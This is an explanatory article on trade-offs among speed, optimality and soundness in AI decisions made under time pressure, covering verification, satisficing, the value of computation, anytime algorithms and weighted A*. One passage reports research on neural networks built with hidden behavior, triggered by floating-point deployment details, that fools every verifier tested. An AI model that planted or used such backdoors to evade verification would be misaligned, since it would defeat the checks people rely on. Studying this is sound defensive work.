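# Speed, optimality and soundness in AI decisions made under time pressure

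## What do speed, optimality and soundness mean for an AI decision?

An AI system decides under time pressure when the value of its answer depends on when it arrives. Programs that steer cars, trade shares or direct emergency vehicles work under this condition, as do language models in charge of equipment that keeps running. Economists, engineers and computer scientists have studied the problem since the 1950s under several names, including bounded rationality, real-time computing and formal verification. Much of their work concerns speed, optimality and soundness. A decision is optimal if no better one was available, and the method behind it is sound if whatever it certifies is true. A designer can usually achieve one or two of these properties before a deadline, but seldom all three.

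### One route, three properties

An ambulance routing program might have a map, an estimated driving time for every stretch of road and a feed of reported closures. A call comes in, and three routes lead to the patient: 9 minutes over an old bridge, 11 through an underpass and 13 by the ring road. A simple version of the program always returns the ring road, so it answers at once. A slower version compares the routes and returns the quickest. A more cautious version returns a route only after proving that the ambulance can get through.

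Speed here means low latency, where latency is the time from when a decision is needed or requested to when the answer arrives. The choice of starting point matters. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested language models on simulated laboratory decisions. It timed some answers from when the request was sent and others from when the measurement came in, which adds the time spent preparing and pacing the request. An emergency patient's wait starts with the call and includes the drive, so five minutes of computing that save four minutes on the road make the wait a minute longer.

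An answer is optimal if no available answer scores better on the stated objective. The bridge is optimal if the objective is to take the fewest minutes. For a patient with a spinal injury, the objective might be a smooth ride, and then the ring road could be optimal. Optimality also depends on which answers are available, so a helicopter counts only if the program can send one.

Soundness is a property of a method, not of a single answer. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verification algorithm sound if everything it reports as true is true. In the ambulance example, the program is sound if every route it certifies as passable is passable. A program that certified routes by tossing a coin might be right tonight, but it would still be unsound because it could also certify a blocked route.

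A sound answer may not be optimal. The ring road is four minutes slower than the bridge, but the program may have confirmed every stretch of it. The program can also prove a limit on how far the route is from optimal. If an ambulance at top speed would need 6.5 minutes to cover the straight line to the patient, no road can be quicker, so the 13-minute route takes at most twice the optimal time. An answer with this kind of guarantee is called bounded-suboptimal. An answer that looks optimal can also be unsound. The 9-minute bridge route has the best time on the list, and a program might certify it only because the map shows a bridge there. If the bridge's weight limit is below the weight of the ambulance, the certificate is false, and the route isn't optimal either, because the ambulance could never have used it.

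Even a careful proof holds only for the description of the world it is based on, so a proof about an ambulance route that uses yesterday's map may not hold on today's roads. Szász and colleagues make this point about neural networks, the trained mathematical functions inside most current AI systems. Verifiers prove properties of the network as a function on exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded arithmetic, where the result can depend on precision and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behavior triggered by such deployment details, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

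### Completeness and the answer "unknown"

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that returned "unknown" for every route would be sound, because it would never certify a bad one, but it would not be complete, meaning able to settle every case given enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, allows a solver to report that a property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown, and requires that a complete solver never return "unknown". *Sciduction* (2012) gives matching definitions for programs that produce answers instead of judging them, such as route-finders. Such a program is sound if everything it outputs meets the specification, and complete if it outputs something whenever a valid answer exists.

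A method can also be complete in a weaker sense without being sound. If a program certifies a route whenever it finds no reported closures, it will certify every passable road, provided the reports contain no false alarms. It will also certify a road that collapsed ten minutes ago and hasn't been reported yet. Szász and colleagues give a similar example for neural networks, a search for inputs that break the network that returns "true" if it finds none. The search confirms every true property, because there is no such input to find, but it may well miss an input that does break the network and so return "true" for a false property.

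Completeness doesn't guarantee an answer by a deadline. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a complete verifier as one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in a finite amount of time, but that time can be arbitrarily long. If a sound and complete method has to stop at a deadline, it may have found neither a proof nor a counterexample. To remain sound, it must then answer "unknown", because "passable" and "blocked" would both be guesses.

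A sound method can be inconclusive even when it has enough time. Some sound methods save effort by computing a range that is certain to contain the true value, and *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, notes that this range may be too loose to prove a property that in fact holds. Suppose a coarse survey guarantees at least 2.6 meters of clearance in the underpass, the ambulance is 2.8 meters tall and the true clearance is 3.1 meters. The ambulance would fit, but the program cannot certify the route from that survey, however long it runs. In the benchmark tests of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifiers had 900 seconds per problem. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came near that limit, but almost a third came in the first seconds, from tools that in effect rejected the problem. Nearly all of the wrong verdicts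 also came in the first seconds.

"Unknown" therefore gives the dispatcher no information about the underpass itself. Treating it as "blocked" may add two minutes on the ring road, and treating it as "passable" loses the guarantee. Somebody has to decide in advance which the system will do.

### Deadlines and moving situations

A deadline is hard if a late answer is useless and soft if a late answer only loses some of its value. Real-time engineers often divide hard deadlines further, keeping "hard" for systems in which one miss counts as total failure, such as a pacemaker, and using "firm" where late results are worthless but an occasional miss is tolerable. Barazandeh and colleagues cite a laboratory reaction that must stop after 35 seconds, which is a hard deadline in the broad sense. The ambulance route has a soft deadline for most calls, since each minute of delay makes the answer somewhat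 less useful, but a hard one at the last junction before the bridge, where the crew must either turn or go straight on.

A system with a hard deadline needs a fallback, a preset action for when no valid answer arrives in time. In the optical-fiber task of Barazandeh and colleagues, the fallback is to reject the sample. The system carries out the model's answer if it is valid and its latency *L* is within the time allowed *s* (*L* ≤ *s*). Otherwise, it carries out the fallback. Anyone judging such a system has to judge the action it took, which may differ from the answer the model eventually gave.

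In many situations the world also changes while the system computes. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a synchronous environment, which waits for the agent to act, with a real-time one, which moves on at its own interval and records a null action if no answer is ready. It describes a "stale state problem", in which an agent reasons from outdated information. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a version of the video game Snake in which the snake keeps moving in its current direction until a new command comes. A language model used as a careful planner worked out a plan from an old position, did not account for the snake's movement since then, and steered it into a wall. Across three games, the average score of this kind of planner fell from 0.92 to 0.05, on a scale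 from 0 to 1, as the time per move shrank.

A changing situation affects all three properties. Once the ambulance has passed a junction, the best route from that junction is no longer the best route, and a proof that the bridge was open at 8:02 does not cover 8:06. A guarantee is harder to prove because it has to hold for every state the world could reach while the program computes. The fallback can also be harmful. Rejecting a sample loses only that sample, but a snake that carries straight on may still hit the wall.

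A system can also separate proposing answers from approving them. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as a test, a proof checker, a second model or a person. A wrong answer that it accepts is a false accept, and a checker is sound only if it has none. A sound checker makes even an unreliable route-finder safe to use, because the system releases only answers that the checker has proved. Checking can also take much less work than searching. A checker can confirm that a proposed route is passable by examining each stretch of it and ignoring every other road on the map, but to confirm that the route is the best one, it has to rule out every alternative.

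### Why the three properties rarely come together

For one trip on a known map, a decision can be fast, optimal and sound. Navigation software finds the quickest route in a fraction of a second and can then check each stretch against the closure list. Achieving all three is harder for more complex tasks. If the ambulance must collect several patients, the number of possible orders is 120 for five stops, about 3.6 million for ten and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Finding the quickest order is the travelling salesman problem. Good exact methods avoid listing every order, but for the general problem, the worst-case running time of every known exact method still grows exponentially with the number of stops.

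Uncertainty multiplies cases in a similar way. If the crew learns whether a doubtful road is open only on reaching it, 30 doubtful roads make more than a billion possible maps, and finding an optimal plan means considering them all. This is called the Canadian traveller problem, and it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Proofs about neural networks face a similar difficulty. Szász and colleagues note that exact verification of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Nobody has found a way to avoid the exponential growth in these problems or proved that it is unavoidable.

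A worst-case bound concerns the hardest instances of a given size, and the instances found in practice may be far easier. For example, solvers have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities. *VeriX* (2022), which explains image classifiers by proving which parts of a picture can change without changing the label, compared a quick, incomplete analysis with a complete search. The quick analysis was often enough for traffic signs, where the permitted changes were small, but a precise answer for handwritten digits, where the changes were larger, often required the complete search. The difficulty depended on the particular question as much as on the size of the problem.

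Under a hard deadline, however, a system that is usually fast can still fail, because even one slow call in a hundred is a missed deadline. Engineers of engine controllers and aircraft software therefore try to establish a worst-case execution time, the longest a task can take on given hardware. When the worst-case bound for an exact method exceeds the time available, designers usually give up optimality.

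### Satisficing

The American social scientist Herbert Simon made the first systematic case for settling for "good enough". In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every option, attaches a value to every outcome and picks the option with the highest value. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or can, make these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed that a decision-maker sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, then look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The search can stop at the first such action. A year later he named this strategy satisficing and argued that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize.

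Simon's rule gives up optimality but guarantees a satisfactory result if every possible outcome of the chosen action is satisfactory and the list of outcomes is correct. It does not guarantee that such an action exists. In the ambulance example, the program would take the first route that is provably passable and gets there within 15 minutes. The ring road qualifies, so the program need not consider the underpass.

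Looking for a "good" move instead of the "best" one can greatly reduce the search in chess. Simon estimated that eight further moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but with this method he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions. This was a rough trial, and he made clear that the method depends on a fair share of the winning positions in chess being recognizable as such.

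The obvious objection is that somebody has to choose the threshold. With a limit of 30 minutes the program accepts almost anything, and with a limit of 8 it finds nothing. Simon's own appendix shows how much information the best threshold requires. In his example, a person selling a house must accept or refuse each day's offer before seeing the next. He proves that the best acceptance price for today equals the amount the seller can expect from refusing today's offer and using the best acceptance prices on later days. Suppose one offer comes on each of three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must take the last. Waiting for day three is worth $15,000 on average, so that is the threshold for day two. With that threshold, reaching day two is worth $16,000 on average, so that is the threshold for day one. This calculation uses the full probability distribution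 of future offers. Simon concedes that the seller needs virtually complete information about it, so choosing the best threshold brings back the demands of economic man.

His answer was that the threshold, which he called the aspiration level, can adjust with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the seller starts high, watches the offers and comes down, without calculating a probability. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) built on this idea, arguing that simple rules for searching through options in sequence can make good choices by exploiting the way information is structured in the decision maker's surroundings. Learning the threshold from experience is reasonable where decisions repeat and feedback is quick. An ambulance service that handles thousands of calls, for example, can learn which threshold works. The approach is much weaker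 for a rare decision with a large and irreversible loss, because a bad first threshold may cause that loss before anyone can adjust it. Sometimes circumstances set the threshold, as when a medical condition determines how many minutes the patient has. Otherwise it depends on what further searching would probably bring and what would be lost by delaying.

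## How long should a system deliberate before it acts?

A system should keep deliberating as long as the next computation is worth more than the delay it causes. Simon's house seller similarly weighed waiting against accepting, but waiting brought the seller new offers. A computer may already have all its data, in which case it gains from waiting only by working out what the data imply. In 1968 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that chess programs choose which lines to examine by weighing the expected benefit of doing so. He used the term "Type II rationality" for behavior that takes into account the time and effort spent reasoning. Hay, Russell and colleagues, in *Selecting Computations* (2012), trace the same idea to a paper that Matheson published independently, also in 1968.

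### What a calculation is worth

The value of computation is the expected gain in decision quality from more computing, minus the cost of the time it takes. In the simplest case, where quality and delay add up on one scale, it is:

value of computation = (expected quality after computing − quality of deciding now) − cost of the delay

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator, and the longer it computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that she is in respiratory failure. Suppose that leaving respiratory failure untreated does 90 units of harm and ventilating her needlessly does 10. Then ventilating is better whenever the probability of failure is above 10%.

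If the current estimate is 60%, and more computing could only move it to somewhere between 40% and 80%, the program will recommend the ventilator regardless of the result, so the extra computing has no value. If the estimate is 12%, the program would still recommend the ventilator, with an expected harm of 8.8 units. Suppose more computing is equally likely to move that estimate to 2% or 22%. At 2% the program would leave the patient off the ventilator, and the expected harm, averaged over both results, would be 4.8 units. More computing would reduce the expected harm by 4 units, so the program should continue if the delay would add less than that. Horvitz and colleagues assume that waiting harms the patient only if she is in respiratory failure, so the expected harm from delay is greater at 60% than at 12%.

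The value of one calculation also depends on the results of others. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a robot that can dig at one of three sites. Finding gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has 5 units of time for tests. The silver test takes 3 units and the others take 2 each. The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, a copper test is useless because copper is worth less, so the robot should test for gold. If there is no silver, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there than gold.

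### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

To apply the rule, a program needs a usable answer at every moment and a forecast of how much that answer will improve. A conventional algorithm may return nothing if it is stopped before it finishes. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithms" for procedures that return an answer whenever they are stopped, and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. In their example, a robot has to classify each object on a conveyor belt before the object reaches the end. Objects arrive at irregular intervals and the belt may speed up, so the robot has much more time for some objects than for others.

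A performance profile is the curve of expected answer quality against computing time. Dean and Boddy distinguish several shapes. A "one-shot" method produces nothing until a fixed moment, then delivers its full quality. Other profiles rise in a straight line, rise and then level off, or show diminishing returns, where each second improves the answer no more than the second before it. A one-shot method works well if the time available hardly varies. If the time varies a lot and several decisions compete for it, the gradual profiles do better, because the system can move time to the decisions it would improve most. With diminishing returns, the conveyor-belt robot can give each slice of time to the object whose answer is improving fastest, among those whose deadlines haven't passed.

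Designers usually estimate a performance profile from past runs, so it describes an average problem and may be badly wrong for the current one. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that a more careful controller adjusts its forecast to the features of each problem. Researchers also draw performance profiles for language models, measuring deliberation by the amount of reasoning text instead of in seconds.

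### How the stakes change the stopping time

Suppose that a program's chance of error after *t* seconds is e^(−t/T), where *T* measures how slowly the method works. An error costs *L*, and each second of delay costs *c*. The expected total cost is then

L·e^(−t/T) + c·t

Another second reduces the expected loss from error by about (L/T)·e^(−t/T) and adds *c* in delay. The two are equal when the chance of error has fallen to cT/L, which happens at

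t* = T · ln(L/(cT))

If *L* is no more than *cT*, any deliberation does more harm than good, so the best stopping time is zero.

With *T* = 2 seconds and *c* = 1, the best stopping time is 7.8 seconds for a loss of 100 and 17.0 seconds for a loss of 10,000. Multiplying the loss by 100 slightly more than doubles the time, because this method cuts its chance of error by a factor of 100 every 9.2 seconds. At these stopping times, the chance of error is 2% in the first case and 0.02% in the second, so the expected loss from error is 2 units in both.

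The formula assumes that the program's immediate answer is certain to be wrong. If that answer instead has a 50% chance of being right, the best stopping time is 1.4 seconds shorter whenever the stakes are high enough to justify thinking at all.

The modest effect of the stakes depends on the exponential curve. If the chance of error instead falls much more slowly, as T/(T + t), the best stopping time is √(LT/c) − T, or 12.1 seconds for a loss of 100 and 139 seconds for a loss of 10,000. The higher stakes justify more than eleven times as much thinking. A designer therefore needs to know both the stakes and the shape of the profile to say how long the system should think.

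A hard deadline can cut deliberation short. If the first program has to answer within 5 seconds, it should use all 5, but its chance of error will still be 8.2%. At stakes of 10,000, that means an expected loss of about 820, compared with 2 at the ideal stopping time of 17 seconds.

### Errors that more thinking cannot remove

Some errors remain however long a program thinks. A route-finder with an outdated map will make the same mistake after an hour as after a minute. To include such errors, suppose that the chance of error falls toward a floor *f* instead of zero:

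chance of error = f + (1 − f)·e^(−t/T)

The best stopping time becomes T · ln((1 − f)L/(cT)). A floor of 5% barely changes the stopping time from the earlier result, but it greatly changes the total expected loss when the stakes are high.

| Loss from an error | Floor | Best stopping time | Chance of error when stopping | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 7.8 s | 2% | 9.8 |
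| 100 | 5% | 7.7 s | 7% | 14.7 |
| 10,000 | none | 17.0 s | 0.02% | 19.0 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 16.9 s | 5.02% | 518.9 |

At the higher stakes, the floor accounts for 500 of the 519 units of expected loss, and longer deliberation can't reduce it without a different method, new information or a safer action. An action with a guaranteed loss of 100 would be far better than any answer the program could reach by deliberating longer with the same method and data. A designer who overlooks the floor would also believe that the error rate is 0.02% when it is about 250 times higher.

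A method with limited accuracy can still be acceptable in an emergency. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) compares two ways of estimating a probability for a patient with breathing trouble. One runs repeated random simulations and eventually becomes very precise. The other leaves out parts of the medical model, so it improves faster at first but less in the long run. Simulation gives the better result at ordinary urgency, but the simplified model does better when the patient's oxygen supply becomes critical. Horvitz also considers a stored default rule, which is available almost at once but never improves. He drew the curves behind these comparisons as illustrations and did not measure them.

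The cost formula can be used to compare a thorough method, which has *T* = 2 seconds and no error floor, with a quick one, which has *T* = 0.5 seconds and an error floor of 5%. If an error costs 100 and delay costs 0.5 per second, the expected total cost is 5.6 for the thorough method and 6.7 for the quick one. If delay costs 2 per second instead, the quick method is better, at 10.6 against 16.9. If the cost of an error then rises to 10,000, the thorough method is better again, at 35 against 510. Urgency favors the quick method and high stakes favor the thorough one, so the two considerations conflict in a high-stakes emergency.

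### Evidence that arrives over time

A system may also delay a decision because new evidence is still coming in. In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald addressed this case with the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses after each observation and stops once the evidence for one of them is strong enough.

Suppose an ambulance dispatch program asks drivers whether an underpass is open or flooded. Each report is right two times in three, the reports are independent, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Every report of "open" doubles the odds that the underpass is open, and every report of "flooded" halves them. The odds therefore depend only on how many more reports one answer has than the other, and a lead of four means odds of 16 to 1. If the program stops at a lead of four, it is wrong 5.9% of the time and needs 10.6 reports on average. A majority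 vote among a fixed number of drivers needs 21 reports to be as accurate, because the program keeps collecting reports even when the early ones all agree. If the program waits for a lead of eight, it is wrong 0.4% of the time and needs 23.8 reports on average.

The general calculation measures evidence by the logarithm of the odds. To reach an error rate of α for both hypotheses, the test stops when the log-odds reach ln((1 − α)/α) in either direction. It ends on the correct side with probability 1 − α and on the wrong side with probability α. The expected net evidence in favor of the truth is therefore

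(1 − 2α) · ln((1 − α)/α)

Dividing this by the average evidence in one observation gives the expected number of observations, apart from a small correction because the last observation may carry the total past the limit. The expression is 2.65 for an error rate of 5% and 5.24 for 0.5%, so making errors ten times rarer about doubles the expected evidence needed. This result assumes that the observations are independent. If the drivers are all repeating one radio bulletin, a lead of eight may provide no more evidence than a single report.

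The number of reports the program requests can differ greatly from the average, because conflicting reports cancel out and the lead can keep returning to zero. Hay and colleagues use a similar example to show that the best policy may have no upper limit on the number of observations. They also prove that the average number is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one observation. If certainty about the underpass were worth 120 seconds and each report took 5 seconds, the best policy would request at most 24 reports on average, but a particular run could take longer. Under a hard deadline, the program would therefore also need a cut-off.

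An unfinished proof can also be evidence that a theorem is true. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, studied a theorem prover that looks for a counterexample in a large but finite set of cases and has a proof only once it has checked them all. The longer it searches without finding one, the more probable the theorem becomes. For example, say a theorem has a 50% chance of being true before the search, and a search of a given length would miss the counterexample to a false theorem 20% of the time. If that search finds no counterexample, Bayes' rule raises the theorem's probability to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 83%.

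A sound prover must still return "unknown" at this point, but a program that controls a machine may have enough information to act if a mistake would do little harm. Horvitz and Klein's rule stops the search when continuing no longer has positive net value. They estimated their probabilities from randomly generated logic problems, so a figure like the 20% could be quite different for problems from another source.

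### Algorithms that need their time limit in advance

Anytime algorithms are interruptible, meaning they can be stopped at any moment without warning. A contract algorithm must be given its time limit before it starts, and it may have nothing useful to return if it is stopped early. A route-finder, for instance, might use the limit to set how much of the map it loads. According to *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020), designers still use contract algorithms because they typically need simpler data structures and are often easier to build and maintain.

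If the system knows the deadline, it can run a contract algorithm once, with the deadline as the time limit. If it doesn't, it can run the algorithm repeatedly with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, starting from scratch each time, and keep the answer from the longest completed run. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) credits this method to Russell and Zilberstein (1991).

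The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. The 8-second run finishes after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. If the interruption comes just before that, the best available answer is from the 4-second run, although a system that had known the deadline could have used nearly 15 seconds. The ratio is 15/4, or 3.75. For a run of 2^k seconds, the finishing time is 2^(k+1) − 1 and the previous run lasted 2^(k−1) seconds, so the ratio is

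(2^(k+1) − 1) / 2^(k−1) = 4 − 1/2^(k−1)

This approaches 4 but never reaches it. An interruption just after a run finishes is much less harmful, with a ratio slightly below 2.

Growth rates other than doubling give worse ratios. If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches a²/(a − 1), which is 4.5 for *a* = 1.5, 4 for *a* = 2 and 4.5 for *a* = 3. According to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018), no schedule of any kind has a ratio below 4 for a single problem on a single processor. The guarantee also requires a minimum time before the first interruption. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that if the interruption can come arbitrarily early, no schedule has a bounded ratio, because the interruption may come before any run has finished. A system that could face such an interruption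 needs a fallback.

A processor four times as fast would make up for the lost time, but without one, cutting a run to about a quarter of its length can raise the error rate by a much larger factor. If the chance of error after t seconds is e^(−t/2), a 4-second run is wrong 13.5% of the time and a 15-second run 0.06%, a ratio of more than 200. If the error rate has already leveled off by 4 seconds, the same loss of time barely raises it.

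### Deciding how long to think also takes time

A system must calculate to estimate the value of its next calculation. It could then ask whether making that estimate is worth the delay, and so on without end. This is the regress objection to the rule. Horvitz acknowledged it in 1987, writing that designers would have to limit the effort spent on such decisions by experience or rule of thumb. Researchers call reasoning about one's own reasoning "metareasoning".

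The complexity results suggest that the objection matters in practice. Conitzer and Sandholm consider a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities and five hours to improve the routes. The company knows exactly how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. The best it can do in five hours is save 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should spend them all on the third city and save 4 units. A company that looks for the fastest immediate improvement can miss this plan, because the third city's big saving comes only after hours of work.

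Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of allocation is NP-complete, and so hard in the worst case. It becomes easy if every profile has diminishing returns throughout, but they point out that real algorithms often have a setup phase with no improvement, or start improving again after switching to a new search technique. Choosing which test to run first, as the digging robot must, is also NP-hard.

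Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, consider an agent that at every step either acts on its current plan or spends the step improving the plan while the world keeps changing. They show that finding the best way to divide the agent's time is at most polynomially harder than making the plan. That can still be much slower, and their construction may have to solve the original planning problem completely before it can determine how long to spend on it. The construction also requires advance knowledge of how the agent's planning will go. Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical and turn to approximations.

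The most common approximation is to evaluate each calculation as if it were the last one before acting. This one-step or "myopic" rule takes little computation, but it can stop too early. Suppose the underpass saves two minutes if it is open and adds six if it is flooded, because the crew has to turn around. It is then worth taking only if the chance that it is open is above 75%. The chance is now 50%, and drivers' reports are again right two times in three. One report can raise the chance to 67% at most, which is not enough to change the route, so a system using the one-step rule gives the report no value and never requests it. Two reports of "open" would raise the chance to 80% and make the underpass the better choice. Asking for two reports saves nearly 7 seconds of driving on average, so it is worthwhile if getting both takes less time than that.

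The one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it would go on computing, the best possible policy would too. They also prove that stopping now is optimal if the one-step rule would stop now and in every situation that further computing could lead to. The underpass example doesn't meet that condition, because after one report of "open" the rule would go on to get a second if it came quickly enough. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the same dependence on later computation in planning, where the value of exploring one branch depends on which other branches the planner will explore later.

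How much a program loses by stopping early depends on the problem. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a task in which a program collects noisy evidence before making a yes-or-no prediction. A correct prediction earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The program could make up to 29 observations, each of which deducted a small amount from its score. The paper's alternative to the one-step rule learned to estimate the value of an observation as a mixture of the one-step value and the value of perfect information. It scored between 6.8% and 35.8% higher than the one-step rule wherever the best policy made more than one observation, and it was never more than 5.2% below that policy. When the deduction was large, the learned estimate was identical to the one-step value because looking further ahead had little benefit.

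The problem was small and had an exact solution for comparison, so the margins may not hold for larger problems. In practice, even the one-step rule can beat a fixed search. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) call the rule's central assumption "untenable in general". Yet their program for the board game Othello used it and beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

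### Choosing a program instead of a decision

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, answer the regress objection by changing what the designer optimizes. They compare four standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action immediately, which is impossible if finding that action takes any time. An agent with "calculative" rationality eventually works out what would have been the best action when it started. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent with "metalevel" rationality chooses the best combination of calculations and action for each decision. This leads to the regress, because choosing the calculations also takes time.

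Their own standard is bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on its hardware would do better, on average, in its environment. The time a program spends deciding how long to think counts against it like any other delay, so a program with an elaborate method for controlling its own thinking may do worse than one that always thinks for 8 seconds. Choosing the best program adds no further reasoning during the decision, because the designer compares finished programs before the deadline clock starts. In the earlier example, a designer could work out the best stopping times for a range of stakes and store them in a table that the program could consult in microseconds.

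Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for a system that picks the best of its available reasoning strategies. Russell and Subramanian apply the term to the whole program. They show how to construct provably bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as the example. They also define a weaker, asymptotic version and construct programs that meet it under any time pressure.

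This reply removes the regress from the moment of decision, but designers also have limited time and an enormous space of possible programs to search. They have to stop searching at some point, usually without proof that they have found the best program. Their choice also depends on a description of the environment. A stopping time tuned on ordinary emergency calls could be far too long or too short during a flood, when road reports go out of date within minutes.

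## What does a planning program give up when it stops early?

A planning program that stops early usually returns a plan that scores worse than the best one. Some programs can prove a limit on how much worse, which makes their early plans bounded-suboptimal. Other fast methods may return a plan that nobody could carry out, and comparing scores can miss that failure.

### Weighted A*

A* (pronounced "A-star") is a standard method for finding the cheapest route through a network. It keeps a queue of places that it has reached but not yet explored. For each place *n*, it records the cost *g*(*n*) of the best route found so far from the start and an estimate *h*(*n*) of the remaining cost to the goal. It repeatedly explores the place with the lowest total

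g(n) + h(n)

and adds or updates the neighbors of that place. The search ends when the goal itself has the lowest total. The resulting route is optimal if the estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost. For an ambulance, the straight-line time at top speed is one such estimate.

Weighted A*, which dates from 1970, multiplies the estimate by a number *w* greater than 1, so the total becomes g(n) + w·h(n). Places that seem close to the goal move up the queue, and the search often explores far fewer places. The route it finds may not be the shortest, but it is at most *w* times as long as the shortest one.

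Suppose an ambulance has two ways to reach a patient. The road through junctions A and C takes 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 minutes. The road through junction B takes 3 + 10 = 13 minutes. B is close to the patient, but the road from there winds around a lake.

| Place | Minutes from the station | Estimate to the patient | Total with *w* = 1 | Total with *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
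| C, through A | 6 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Patient, through B | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Patient, through A and C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Plain A* explores the station, B, A and C, then returns the 10-minute route. With *w* = 2, the search explores only the station and B. The patient's total is then 13 and A's is 16, so the search returns the 13-minute route.

The bound holds because, until the search ends, the queue always contains some place *n* on an optimal route that the search has reached at the lowest possible cost. The estimate is admissible, so g(n) + h(n) is at most the optimal cost, and

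g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ w·(g(n) + h(n)) ≤ w × optimal cost

The search returns the goal only when no other total in the queue is lower. The goal's total is the cost of the route found, so that cost is also at most *w* times the optimum. In the example, junction A is such a place, and 13 ≤ 16 ≤ 20.

### Anytime Repairing A*

A designer who doesn't know the deadline can't easily choose *w* in advance. In 2003, Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, in *ARA*, described Anytime Repairing A*, or ARA*, which runs weighted A* with a falling series of weights:

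1. Start with a large *w* and search until no waiting place has a lower total than the goal. Explore each place at most once. If a cheaper way to an explored place turns up, put that place on a separate list.
2. Return the route and a bound on its cost.
3. Lower *w*, move the places on the separate list back into the queue, and recalculate the totals.
4. Continue searching with the costs already found, and return to step 2 until the bound reaches 1 or time runs out.

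The bound in step 2 is the smaller of *w* and this ratio:

cost of the route found / lowest g(n) + h(n) among the waiting places

The denominator is a lower bound on the shortest possible travel time, because any faster route would have to pass through one of the places still in the queue. After the search with *w* = 2, the ambulance program has a 13-minute route, and the lowest g + h in the queue is 9, at junction A, so it can report a bound of 13/9, or about 1.44. This is much tighter than 2. The true ratio is 1.3.

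If the program now lowers *w* to 1.5, A's total falls to 12.5. That is below 13, so the search explores A and then C, and finds the 10-minute route. Only the patient remains in the queue, at 10 minutes, so the ratio is 1, which proves the route optimal even though *w* is still 1.5. The program has explored four places in all, the same number as plain A*.

Lowering *w* in steps takes little extra computation because each search reuses earlier work. In a small grid example from Likhachev and colleagues, lowering *w* from 2.5 to 1.5 meant exploring one more cell, while a fresh search explored 15. The three rounds down to *w* = 1 explored 23 cells in total, compared with 20 for a single optimal search. On a simulated robot arm with six joints, ARA* took about 5.5 minutes to go from *w* = 3 to a provably optimal path. Plain A* took 5.3 minutes but produced no path until the end.

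The time saved at the start can matter more than the first plan's inefficiency. Likhachev and colleagues also planned routes for an outdoor robot, accounting for its position, direction and speed. Optimal planning took 11.2 seconds, while ARA* produced its first plan in 0.56 seconds with *w* = 2.5. Twenty-five seconds after receiving the goal, a robot with the optimal planner was still near the start of its path. The robot with ARA* was much further along, and its plan had become optimal on the way.

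### Optimality gaps

Integer-programming solvers use the same kind of bound. They handle problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many ambulances to place at each station. A solver keeps the best valid plan found so far and a lower bound from an easier version of the problem, for example one that allows half an ambulance. Removing a restriction can't make the best plan worse, so the easier version never costs more than the true optimum. The optimality gap is commonly

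(cost of the best plan − lower bound) / cost of the best plan

If the best plan has a total response time of 520 minutes and the lower bound is 500, the gap is 3.8%. In the route example, a cost of 13 and a lower bound of 9 give a gap of 31%.

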